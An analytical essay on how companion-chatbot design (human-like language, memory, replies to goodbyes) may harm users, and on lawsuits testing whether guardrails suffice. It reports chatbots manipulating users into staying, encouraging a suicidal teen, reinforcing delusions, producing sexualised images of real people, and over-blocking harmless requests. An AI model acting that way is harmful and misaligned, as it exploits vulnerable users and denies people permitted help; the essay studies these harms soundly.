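The maker of a companion app writes the model's instructions, but also decides whether the chatbot has a name, a voice and a memory, and how it responds when someone wants to leave. Critics argue that these choices do harm even when the chatbot never writes anything forbidden. Experiments support part of this argument, finding that human-like language makes young people feel closer to a chatbot and that clingy replies to a goodbye keep users talking. The evidence that such features make people lonelier or more dependent is weaker, partly because people who are already struggling may be the most drawn to them.

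### The argument against human-like design

The critics' argument starts with users' trust in chatbots. *Chatbots Are Not People* (Claypool, 2023), a report for the American consumer group Public Citizen, lists cues that make software seem like a person, including the word "I", a human-sounding voice, a face, expressions of emotion, pauses and "um", and anecdotes about a life outside the app. People respond to such cues even when they know they are dealing with software. The report describes an experiment from 2000 in which participants used a computer and then rated it. Those who entered their ratings on the same computer rated it more positively than those who used another computer or paper, although they firmly denied that computers have feelings.

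The next step is attachment, because a chatbot that remembers last week's quarrel and answers at three in the morning can seem more reliable than a friend. Bhat and Long (2025), in *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, argue that a phrase such as "I'll remember that" makes stored data look like a shared history. Companies have a reason to prolong the relationship, because many companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases.

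A chatbot can harm a user without writing a single harmful sentence. "I'm always here for you" is kind to read once, but someone who reads it every night for a year might stop calling friends. A content filter would not prevent this, because no individual message contains anything to block.

Critics disagree somewhat about who is responsible for these harms and how to reduce them. Luria (2025), a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, wants companies to remove the illusion of a personality, at least by default. In *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design*, Luria doubts that telling users they are talking to software will do much, since most already know. Raedler, Swaroop and Pan go further in *AI Companions Are Not The Solution To Loneliness*, arguing from earlier research that many of the harms are foreseeable and preventable results of design choices. In *Anthropomorphism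 as Social Affordance*, Maeda and Stark (2025) argue that developers, users, culture and institutions together turn a chatbot into a social "agent", so no single group can fix the problem.

Claypool reasonably argues that companies could train some of the human-like language out of their models, since they already pay contractors to help train out abusive language. Later research suggests that this is technically feasible. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a way to adjust how strongly a model seeks a relationship. The researchers added a multiple λ of one direction to the activations of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, much as other researchers have done with refusal. At λ = 1 the model was warm and sought a relationship, at λ = −1 it was formal and avoided one, and at 0 it behaved as usual. In a test with 297 people,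 the change in behaviour was proportional to λ, and the model's answers stayed coherent.

However, Claypool accepts that human-like design isn't always abusive. For example, a voice makes a satellite navigation device easier to use while driving. He would accept features that make a product more useful with as little deception as possible, and object to those that add little except deception. This test works well for a search engine or a bank's help desk, but it is harder to apply to a companion app, because its users want a feeling of company.

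### Human-like language and closeness

Bhat and Long checked how common these features are. In early 2025, one of them sent ten prompts to each of six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Replika and Character.AI. Across these products they found replies that appeared gradually as if someone were typing, a warm tone, personal names and references to past conversations. Character.AI also gave warm, approving replies to prompts about violence. Bhat and Long say their audit can't show how any feature affects users. They overstate the case against the typing effect, which they call technically unnecessary because the full reply is usually ready almost at once. Models write one token at a time, so showing words as they arrive can save the user from waiting.

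Kim, Xie and Yang tested the effect of chatbot style directly in *I am here for you* (2025). They recruited 284 US adolescents aged 11 to 15, each with a parent. Everyone read two conversations of about the same length in which a student complains that classmates ignored their ideas. In one, the chatbot uses a "relational" style, telling the student that it cares and is always there to listen. In the other, it uses a "transparent" style, pointing out that AI has no feelings and describing what often helps in such situations.

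The table shows the adolescents' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Quality | Relational style | Transparent style | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 |
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 |
| Likeability | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.61 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 |

Adolescents preferred the relational chatbot more often than the transparent one, while parents were more likely than their children to choose the transparent one. Kim and colleagues conclude that both styles seemed similarly helpful, so a company could reduce some of the closeness without losing the help. Their averages support this less clearly than the researchers suggest, since the two styles differed more in helpfulness than in trust.

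The two conversations also differed in several ways. The relational chatbot praised the student, promised support and spoke as "I", while the other cited research and talked about students in general, so the experiment can't show which cue matters most. It also measured only first impressions of someone else's conversation, and an adolescent who rates a transcript highly may never become attached to a chatbot.

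Results from live conversations are less uniform. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), people in several countries talked freely with a chatbot in their own languages. Making it more human-like often increased engagement, but increased trust only in some groups. The researchers measured trust with a survey and a game with a real reward, so they didn't rely only on what people said. The first step of the critics' argument therefore holds better for closeness than for trust. A company that tested a persona in one country could easily misjudge its effect in another.

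### Attachment through memory

Most of the evidence about memory and constant availability comes from users' own accounts. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* summarises a post by someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion chatbot over more than a year. The user became attached to it through its continuity and personalisation. When an update made it more distant, the user felt rejected and grieved, despite knowing it wasn't human.

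In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), another person describes enjoying having "someone" available around the clock who gave endless compliments. A third had moved away and gone for years without kind human company before feeling loved by a chatbot. This account fits the critics' argument, but it also fits the view that the isolation came first and the chatbot provided the company the person lacked.

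An earlier study by Laestadius and colleagues analysed 582 posts about mental health from a Reddit community for users of Replika, a companion app, and found patterns of emotional dependence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people chose to write these posts, so the posts show what forms dependence can take, but not how common it is or what caused it. They also provide no comparison of the same chatbot with and without a memory, which would be a much better test of this step.

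Making a chatbot colder may protect future users, but the reactions to updates suggest that it may hurt those who are already attached. Replika's users also reported something like grief when the company removed erotic role-play. A gradual change would probably be kinder, but it would leave people using the old design for longer.

### What companion apps do at a goodbye

The best evidence that design keeps people talking comes from De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, using a list of 60 farewell phrases. At least one phrase appeared in 23.2% of conversations on Cleverbot, an old general chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in each of two newer datasets. The share rose above half in the longest conversations.

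De Freitas and colleagues then tested how popular companion apps, including Replika, Chai and Character.AI, reply to goodbyes. They call these "real farewells", but GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion before saying goodbye. Across 1,200 farewells, the apps replied with an emotionally manipulative message 37% of the time. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?"), while others hinted at a secret or a selfie the user would miss. Human users might have said goodbye differently, but that probably wouldn't make the replies less manipulative. The manipulative replies came after only four exchanges, so they don't require a long relationship.

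Experiments with 3,300 American adults compared manipulative replies to a user's goodbye with ordinary ones. The manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. This may still be little extra time, because most people do very little after saying goodbye. For example, if ten people who receive an ordinary reply send one more message in total, a 14-fold increase would mean 14 messages, an average of 1.4 each. The experiments show that manipulative replies delay an exit, but not that they create dependence.

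The reasons people stayed are more worrying than the ratio. They continued because they were curious or angry, and enjoyment didn't explain the effect, so a company that treats extra minutes as proof that people like its product could be badly mistaken. The same tactics also made participants more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or coercive. Companies therefore have some reason to drop the crudest appeals, but less reason to drop subtler ones, such as a teasing hint about a selfie.

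A guardrail could fix much of this. A goodbye is easy to detect, and an operator could forbid guilt and pleading in the reply. But the model might still be instructed to act like a possessive lover, and it could then be just as possessive mid-conversation, where the rule wouldn't apply.

Some of these appeals don't come from a model. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* quotes a user who objected to a message about deleting an account because it mentioned "the love that we shared". The message was part of the app, so a safer model wouldn't have prevented it.

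### Do companions make people lonelier?

The largest trial of the later steps is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from MIT and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to one of nine conditions for four weeks, combining text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, and detected no significant effects of the assigned condition on any of them. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse results, whichever condition they were in.

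This counts against the claim that an engaging voice has a large effect in the first month. It says less about small effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups of *n* people at the usual statistical threshold, researchers need a difference of about

$$d \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

where *d* is measured in standard deviations, a unit of how much people's scores vary. With nine equal groups of 109 people, *d* is about 0.38. Comparing one kind of voice with another across all the topics gives 327 people per group and a *d* of about 0.22. Adjusting for people's starting scores would improve on these figures, but an effect of 0.1 could still go unnoticed, and it could matter for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Everyone in the trial also used a chatbot, so it couldn't show whether having one is better or worse than having none.

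The worse results among heavy users could mean that using a chatbot more makes people lonelier, or that lonely people use chatbots more. Suppose that chatbots have no effect on loneliness, that one user in five is lonely, and that half of the lonely users become heavy users, compared with a tenth of the others. Then 56% of heavy users would be lonely, against 12% of light users. Researchers can adjust for how lonely people were at the start of a study, but this doesn't account for later events, such as a breakup in the second week, that may lead someone to talk to a chatbot more.

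The same caution applies to *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through less contact with people. Critics expect this pattern, but the prediction doesn't show that removing the companion would restore that contact.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or, as a control, playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one week and after two, but the difference had disappeared by the end.

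People who wanted company more at the start tended to see Replika as more human, and those who saw it that way reported a larger effect on their relationships. Guingrich and Graziano think this may be cause for concern. But the reported effects were mostly positive, and scores on a separate social health scale weren't linked to how human participants thought Replika was. The researchers didn't control how human Replika seemed to each participant, so this part of the study has the same weakness as comparisons between heavy and light users. Some participants attributed a mind to the word games, which supports Maeda and Stark's view that human-likeness comes partly from the user.

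*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. This counts against the claim that companions are inherently addictive. But it is weak evidence about people who seek out a companion and talk to it for hours, because the participants were assigned a chatbot and paid to use it briefly each day.

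Differences between users don't rule out the design as a cause of harm, though. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot had worse relationships with family and friends, and more stress and anxiety, than those who preferred the transparent one or liked both. The chatbot's style didn't cause those problems, since the adolescents had only just read the conversations. But if a feature appeals most to the people it is most likely to harm, its average effect across all users will understate the danger to them, and a company can predict who will use it most.

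### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI that October. According to her complaint, he had spent months in romantic and sexual conversations with chatbots on the platform, especially one based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. He withdrew from his usual activities and told the chatbot about his suicidal thoughts. In their last exchange, he wrote that he could come home to it right then, and it replied, "please do, my sweet king".

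A list of forbidden phrases would not have caught that reply. A filter that checked the whole conversation might have detected the danger, because he had written openly about suicide before. The chatbot had also sometimes told him not to hurt himself, but it stayed in character and added that it would die if it lost him. This met the most basic requirement of a safety response but gave him another reason to feel bound to the character. A plain crisis message would have avoided that problem, but it would have left the romance unchanged.

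The complaint doesn't establish what caused his death. Luria treats the case as clear proof that conversations with chatbots can do real harm, but an untested complaint can't prove that. The argument that such a death was foreseeable is stronger. Five months before he died, Claypool had described the suicide of a Belgian man who spent weeks talking to a chatbot on another companion app, Chai. According to news reports, the chatbot had sent the man messages expressing love and jealousy.

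Character.AI first responded to Garcia's lawsuit mainly with guardrails. It announced a pop-up with a crisis line, a notice after an hour of use, a revised reminder that the characters aren't real, and changes to reduce sensitive content for minors. It later added a separate model for teenagers and reports for parents. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed.

On 29 October 2025 the company went much further, saying it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower that limit over the following weeks. Teenagers could still use characters to make videos and stories. The company also introduced new age checks.

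For the teenagers it reaches, the ban removes the relationship itself, leaving no intimate conversation for a filter to monitor. This is closer to removing a cause than any of the earlier measures. But the ban depends on age checks that a determined teenager may get around, and it leaves the product unchanged for a lonely 19-year-old. Some teenagers will also move to other chatbots. The ban shows that the company could offer teenagers its characters without offering them a relationship, but it isn't evidence that the design caused Setzer's death, because the company adopted it under pressure from lawsuits and regulators.

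### Grok's image editing

Product design can also encourage misuse by people who have no emotional attachment to the chatbot. In late December 2025, the social network X made it very easy to edit other people's photographs with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Users could ask Grok to alter a photograph that a stranger had posted, and it would publish the result in a public reply. Many users asked it to put women in bikinis or transparent clothing, and some did this with pictures of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

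On 9 January 2026, X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images through public replies. Subscribers could still make the same pictures, and free users could still edit images through other parts of X and through Grok's own app and website.

On 14 January, X said it had stopped Grok on X from editing images to put real people in revealing clothing, including for subscribers, and would block the generation of such images where they are illegal. The flood of public images largely stopped, but journalists soon found that Grok's separate app would still undress people in photographs. Reuters reporters later tested Grok with pictures of themselves and colleagues, and it produced sexualised images in most of their attempts, even when they said the person had not agreed.

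The main difficulty for a filter here is judging consent. A picture of a woman in a bikini may be her own holiday photograph or an attack on her, and the image alone doesn't show which. A product could avoid much of the problem by letting people edit only their own pictures, or by requiring the poster's permission before anyone else can edit a photograph. Publishing the result under the victim's own post was also a product decision, and it made the harm worse.

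The case is also evidence for stronger filters. ChatGPT and Gemini can also edit photographs, but their makers had set stricter limits on sexual images of real people. People sometimes got around those limits, but nobody reported abuse on a similar scale. Grok combined a feature that made abuse easy with weak rules about what it would produce, and fixing either would probably have prevented a large share of the images. A filter would have to work everywhere people could use the same model, and X's restrictions failed to do that for several weeks.

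### The case for leaving the design alone

Earlier work by De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion can reduce loneliness, largely because people feel heard. If feeling heard depends on a warm, personal style, removing that style could remove the benefit along with the risk. Luria argues that a chatbot can be supportive without claiming to have felt the same way as the user. That is plausible for advice about a school project, where Kim and colleagues found high helpfulness ratings for both styles, but someone who wants company may need more than good advice.

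The benefit also depends on what the chatbot replaces. A 2026 study by Li, Folk and colleagues compared daily contact with a highly supportive chatbot to contact with a randomly chosen human peer. The human was better for loneliness, according to the headline of beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. This would be a good reason for a university to introduce its students to one another before buying them a chatbot, but the finding is less helpful to someone who has no such peer available or is afraid to talk to one.

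Adults can also reasonably object to other people deciding which relationships are good for them. Many users know exactly what they are talking to and still find it comforting. This argument is much weaker for a 12-year-old. Respect for choice would justify a warm companion, but not one that responds to a goodbye with guilt and pleading, because the user has already chosen to leave and the messages pressure them to stay.

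Severe harm may also be too rare for the trials to detect. If one user in 10,000 came to serious harm, a trial with 981 people would have only about a 9% chance of including even one of them, but among 100 million users there would be 10,000. A trial that finds no average effect therefore can't rule out cases like the one Garcia describes. But with so many users, some will also suffer a crisis for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, so a list of tragic cases can't establish the rate of harm either.

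A design change can be as superficial as a filter. OpenAI introduced reminders to take a break in August 2025, and some new laws require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human. Like other scripted safety messages, these notices interrupt the conversation briefly, and the user can dismiss them and return to the same persona with the same memory and the same reasons to stay.

A company could also change the product more deeply by stopping its chatbot from claiming feelings, letting conversations end at the first goodbye, or making memory opt-in. The first two changes have some experimental support, at least for reducing closeness and unwanted engagement. Memory needs its own trial, ideally one that runs much longer than four weeks and includes people who already use companions heavily. Companies could run such a trial more easily than a university could because they can randomly assign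 users to different versions of an app, but they would need to measure loneliness and dependence as well as time spent in the app.

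## Do guardrails mainly protect companies from liability?

A company that studied whether its chatbot made people lonelier could protect them better, but it would also create evidence for anyone who later sued. Critics see guardrails as safer for the company, because the company can look careful without learning or changing much. Legal pressure helps explain when some companies acted, but less so what they built. By December 2026, none of the main lawsuits had produced a ruling on whether a chatbot's guardrails were good enough.

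### Motive and effect

A shop may salt its icy steps only because it fears a lawsuit, but its customers are still less likely to fall. Liability law relies on this motive, since companies that have to pay for injuries have a reason to prevent them even if they care only about money. The motive becomes a problem when a measure reduces what a company pays by much more than it reduces harm.

Suppose a chatbot seriously injures ten people a year, and courts make its maker pay $4 million in half of the cases. Warning messages would cost $1 million and prevent two injuries, while a redesign would cost $10 million and prevent eight. If courts usually accept the warnings as a defence, the company might pay for only two of the eight remaining injuries, for a total cost of $9 million. With the redesign, it would pay for one of the two remaining injuries, for a total of $14 million. The company would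 save $5 million by choosing the warnings, although the redesign would prevent four times as many injuries.

If the warnings carry no weight in court, the company pays for four of the eight injuries, the warnings cost it $17 million in all, and the redesign becomes the cheaper choice. So even a purely selfish company might fix an underlying cause if courts don't accept a cheaper measure.

### Comparing the motives with the record

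If companies built guardrails mainly to avoid liability, we would expect scripted warnings, fixes that follow lawsuits or bad publicity, and little effort to find out what happens to users. If safety were the main purpose, we would expect them to act before anyone sued, work on harms that rarely lead to lawsuits, and measure whether people were better off.

The timing mostly fits the liability explanation, at least for harm to users. Character.AI announced its crisis pop-up after Megan Garcia sued. On the day Adam Raine's parents sued, OpenAI explained how its safeguards weaken in long conversations. This isn't conclusive, because a company can also learn about a problem from a lawsuit. But Character.AI had less excuse for not knowing about the problem, because Claypool had described a similar death involving a rival app more than a year before Garcia's lawsuit.

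The guardrails themselves fit the liability explanation less well. OpenAI retrained its models to respond better to people in distress, which takes much more work than adding a disclaimer. Anthropic reduced sycophancy in relationship advice, although it would be very hard to win damages over flattering advice about a quarrel. Anthropic's most elaborate filters cover biological and chemical weapons, whereas the lawsuits against chatbot makers mostly concern suicide, delusions, medical advice and violence. Anthropic may still fear a ruinous lawsuit after an attack, or want a better product. Even scripted warnings are weak evidence of a legal motive, since plaintiffs ask for them too. TRT Haber reported that Bowen Wan's parents wanted one on every message.

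Companies also publish information that helps people sue them. The Raines' lawyers cite OpenAI's own test scores. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* argues that OpenAI's research on false answers shows the company could foresee the harm those answers cause. A company concerned only with lawsuits would probably publish less, although disclosure can help it argue that it warned people.

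Critics have a stronger case on measurement. The results OpenAI published for its October 2025 update count acceptable answers but don't show whether anyone got help after receiving one. OpenAI has studied some outcomes, including loneliness in the trial with MIT, but much less is known about what people do after they see a crisis message.

Fear of liability may discourage this kind of research. People who sue can demand a company's internal documents, and in New Mexico's case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, jurors saw employee warnings the company had disregarded. A chatbot company that never studies dependence has no such findings to hand over, but it can also be liable for risks it should have known about.

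### What someone suing has to prove

Product liability law makes manufacturers responsible for injuries caused by defective products used in intended or foreseeable ways. The rules vary between US states, but most of the lawsuits combine strict liability with negligence. Under strict liability, the injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the injury, but doesn't have to show that the company was careless. A negligence claim requires proof that the company owed the person a duty of care and caused the injury by breaching it.

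A design defect is a fault in the design itself, so every copy of the product shares it. In *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, an article for defence lawyers, Kerschner, Ross and Gibbons (2026) describe two ways to argue that a chatbot has one: it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. Either way, they expect the outcome to depend on whether there was a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer version that the company could feasibly have made.

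The alternatives that plaintiffs propose are slightly awkward for critics of guardrails because they include guardrails, such as flat refusals to discuss self-harm and automatic endings to conversations in a crisis. A plaintiff can argue that the lack of a guardrail was the defect without identifying the deepest cause of the harm. Stanford Law School makes this argument about *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, in which ChatGPT allegedly told a woman that her lawyer's advice was wrong. It argues that the defect was OpenAI's failure to build the model to refuse to practise law.

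Linking a chatbot's answer to a particular design choice can be difficult. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as writing in 2025 that nobody knows precisely why a model produces certain words over others. But plaintiffs may not need to explain every word. OpenAI chose to reward answers that users liked and to give ChatGPT a memory, and a court can assess those choices without knowing how the model produced a particular sentence.

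A company can also be liable for failing to warn people about a risk. Plaintiffs say chatbot makers should have warned users about false answers and emotional reliance, and parents about the dangers to children. A company can reply that nobody could have known about the risk at the time, or that a warning wouldn't have changed what the person did.

Causation will probably be the hardest element to prove. Many of the people in these cases were already ill or under great strain, and experts will disagree about how much the chatbot added. Courts may also reject claims that involve no physical injury. In December 2025, a federal court in New York dismissed addiction claims against the gambling company DraftKings, holding that product liability claims under New York law require a physical injury. Similar rulings elsewhere could bar claims by people who suffered months of delusion but no physical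 harm.

### Arguments for ending a case early

Chatbot companies can also try to end a lawsuit before a court examines their guardrails. One way is to argue that a chatbot is a service and so falls outside strict product liability, which applies to products. OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its San Francisco filings. Courts have disagreed on this question in social media cases. In 2023, a California court dismissed a negligent design claim after finding that Facebook was more like a service. The same year, a federal court declined to classify whole platforms and considered whether each disputed feature was a product. That approach would suit chatbots well, since a feature such as memory or voice is easier to assess separately than everything a chatbot writes.

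Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects online services from many claims over content that other people post. The protection applies poorly to chatbots because they write their own replies. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), a Section 230 defence for chatbots is highly unlikely to succeed.

The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, is a more serious obstacle. FIRE, an American free-speech group, explains that the amendment limits lawsuits as well as censorship, because a court that awards damages for speech is using the power of the state. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, two people sued the publisher of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* after the book led them to eat poisonous mushrooms and they needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court ruled against them, reasoning that the ideas in a book are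 not a product, even if its paper and print may be. Another appeals court rejected a mother's claim that the game Dungeons & Dragons was responsible for her son's suicide.

### What the Garcia ruling settled

Character.AI used the service and free-speech arguments when it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss Garcia's lawsuit over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. At this stage, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. In May 2025, the court let the claims of defective design and failure to warn go forward.

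Lawyers describe the ruling in different ways. According to National Law Review, the court treated the chatbot as a product for these claims because they concerned specific design features. Kerschner and colleagues write that it remained an open question whether the chatbot was a product. Both descriptions may be fair, because a judge can treat something as a product in an early ruling without settling the question for trial.

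The court also accepted that Character.AI could rely on its users' right to receive speech. It wasn't prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech, but it didn't rule that the output was unprotected either. It refused to certify an early appeal, and the parties had settled by the end of January 2026, before an appeals court could review the reasoning or a jury could hear the evidence. The ruling shows that a case like Garcia's can survive an early challenge, but it doesn't establish that the app was defective or caused Setzer's death.

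### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

In November 2025, plaintiffs' lawyers asked the California courts to coordinate eight lawsuits over ChatGPT, including one by Allan Brooks. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of the eight were over deaths. In four of those, the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of breaking a California law against deliberately encouraging suicide.

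Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request for coordination on 3 February 2026 in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). There were twelve cases by then. Coordination lets one judge manage how the cases are prepared for trial, but each plaintiff still has to prove their own claim. OpenAI supported the request, while Adam Raine's father and the bank representing the estate of Suzanne Adams, whom her son had killed, opposed it. Murphy found the cases complex and suitable for coordination, but did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective.

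In their petition, the plaintiffs object to both surface measures and underlying causes. They allege that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable testing and guardrails, and they also object to its memory, human-like manner and sycophancy. Making both kinds of claim helps the plaintiffs, but what a victory would change depends on which claims succeed. If they won only because the guardrails were inadequate, OpenAI could respond by adding filters. It would have more reason to change the product or retrain the model if they won because of the memory or the sycophancy.

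Ethan Schulman, the judge who now oversees the cases, appointed a leadership team for the plaintiffs in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December there were 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), a report by the local news site The San Francisco Focal. The parties were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product.

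In one of the newer cases, the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, alleges that his son told ChatGPT in late March 2026 that he was having suicidal thoughts, and that the chatbot didn't end the conversation. Mathias died that April. OpenAI responded to the Wan family's case by pointing out that the user had an older model, but it can't easily say the same here because it had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February. If the allegations are true, the problem wasn't limited to GPT-4o.

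### The Soelberg ruling

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. His estate sued OpenAI in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced his belief that she was spying on him and trying to kill him. The bank representing her estate sued in state court, in one of the cases that Murphy coordinated.

OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to pause or dismiss the case before him because it was similar to the state case. A federal court can do this under the *Colorado River* doctrine, but only in "exceptional" circumstances (Daily Journal, 2026). Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026 because he doubted that the state case would resolve everything in the federal one. His ruling was procedural, although the headline of Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* could suggest more. It allows both cases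 to continue without deciding whether the chatbot was defective or caused either death.

Seeborg's reasoning may still matter for guardrails. He observed that whether ChatGPT encouraged violence against Adams is a different question from whether it encouraged Soelberg's suicide, and that OpenAI might have known about one risk and not the other. A company could have good safeguards against suicide and very poor ones for a user who believes his mother is plotting against him.

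OpenAI makes a different defence when a user deliberately harms someone else. In lawsuits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, it argues that a chatbot maker isn't liable when criminals use factual information, according to Field (2026) in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. This argument is stronger for facts anyone could look up than for replies that encourage a delusion. But one victim's widow also alleges that ChatGPT failed to recognise the threat in the gunman's messages. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* that OpenAI asked the court in late November to dismiss the amended complaints.

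### What the Meta verdicts can suggest

Juries have already reached verdicts on the design and safety of social media. On 24 March 2026, New Mexico won $375 million in penalties from Meta for misleading consumers about safety and endangering children. The next day, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design and operation of their platforms and awarded a young plaintiff $6 million. The judge upheld that verdict in June. According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, the judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff regardless of the content on it. Meta said it expected to win on appeal.

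Stanford Law School overstates the similarity when it calls the legal setup in these cases identical to that in *Nippon Life*. An endless feed works the same way whatever the posts contain, so a jury can consider the feed separately from the posts. A chatbot's sycophancy consists of what it writes, so its design and content are much harder to separate. The comparison works better for memory, or for notifications that bring people back to an app.

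The New Mexico case also shows that advertising safety can create legal risk. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report that the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 mainly claim the company called its products safe when they were harmful. The states accuse OpenAI of presenting a façade of safety, citing its age ratings and guardrails that are easy to get around. Some private plaintiffs go further and argue that a company that sets up safety teams and promises to protect users takes on a legal duty to do so properly. Kerschner and colleagues say courts haven't accepted a broad version of this argument. If they did, guardrails would give companies less legal protection than critics suppose, and a cautious lawyer might even advise companies to promise less.

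### A hundred referrals to help

OpenAI relies partly on a guardrail in its defence against the Raines, saying ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. The company also blamed his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, according to NBC News, quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

The referrals show that ChatGPT often recognised that something was wrong, but not that it responded well the rest of the time. The family says OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm. If there were only slightly more than 100 referrals and each answered a different flagged message, nearly three-quarters of the flagged messages got no referral. The two figures come from opposing sides and may count different things, so the comparison is rough. More importantly, a hundred good replies don't make up for the dangerous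 ones the family alleges.

A better test would be to check whether, after each referral, Adam said he had spoken to someone, and whether ChatGPT stuck to its advice or returned to the same subject a few messages later. The court can examine this because it has the full transcripts. If the family's account is broadly right, the guardrail activated repeatedly without changing the course of events.

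Even then, referrals might help some people. Suppose one in ten people who see a crisis message then gets help that prevents a suicide. Those people have no reason to sue, so courts would only hear about some of the rest. Lawsuits can show how a guardrail fails, but they are a very poor way to estimate how often it works.

The referrals could help either side in court. OpenAI can argue that Adam ignored more than 100 suggestions to seek help, so one more warning would have made no difference. That may be a reasonable answer to a claim about missing warnings, but it is also a strong argument that repeating the suggestion was an inadequate safeguard. The Raines can argue that each referral is evidence that OpenAI's product had detected the danger.

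The misuse argument is better evidence for the critics' view. Kerschner and colleagues note that defendants may try to limit their liability by showing that a user got around a guardrail. The guardrail could then protect the company legally even though it had failed to protect the user. This argument should be weaker where the company could foresee that users would get around the guardrail, as it usually can with a determined teenager.

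Bowen Wan's case raises a similar problem. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes* reports that ChatGPT first advised medical supervision when she asked about reducing her epilepsy medicine. Her parents allege that it then helped her avoid seeing a doctor, in which case the earlier advice protected nobody.

### Too many guardrails, or too few?

FIRE worries that broad liability would make chatbots much less useful. It cites a tracker that lists nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. A chatbot company can't check each sentence before publishing it, as a newspaper can, so FIRE expects companies that fear lawsuits to block whole subjects. They might start with practical questions, such as which chemicals are safe for cleaning a bathroom, because the answers can lead to injuries.

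This fear is plausible, since Anthropic already blocks many harmless cybersecurity requests to reduce the risk of misuse, and a company facing large damages could do the same with medicine. But FIRE's comparison with books has limits. Unlike the mushroom guide, which gave every reader the same text, ChatGPT was allegedly responding to symptoms Wan had described. FIRE partly accepts these limits when it says that a chatbot acting as a companion or agent may raise different questions from one that supplies information.

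Burt, Maietta and Posniewski give the opposite warning in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*. They say that relying only on filters exposes companies to significant liability, because filters screen for obvious violations while legal risk usually depends on context. A chatbot can give misleading medical advice or discriminate against someone without using a banned word. They write that a company with only guardrails "may just be managing appearances".

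All three work at Luminos.AI and may have a commercial interest in persuading companies to do more. They also describe filters as mostly simple and cheap, which is no longer true of the best ones. Still, they sensibly ask which risks the guardrails leave out, what evidence shows that the guardrails work, and what happens when they fail. They also recommend testing how a model behaves with ordinary users, not only with attackers. A company with good answers to these questions would be in a better position in court, and its users would probably be safer too.

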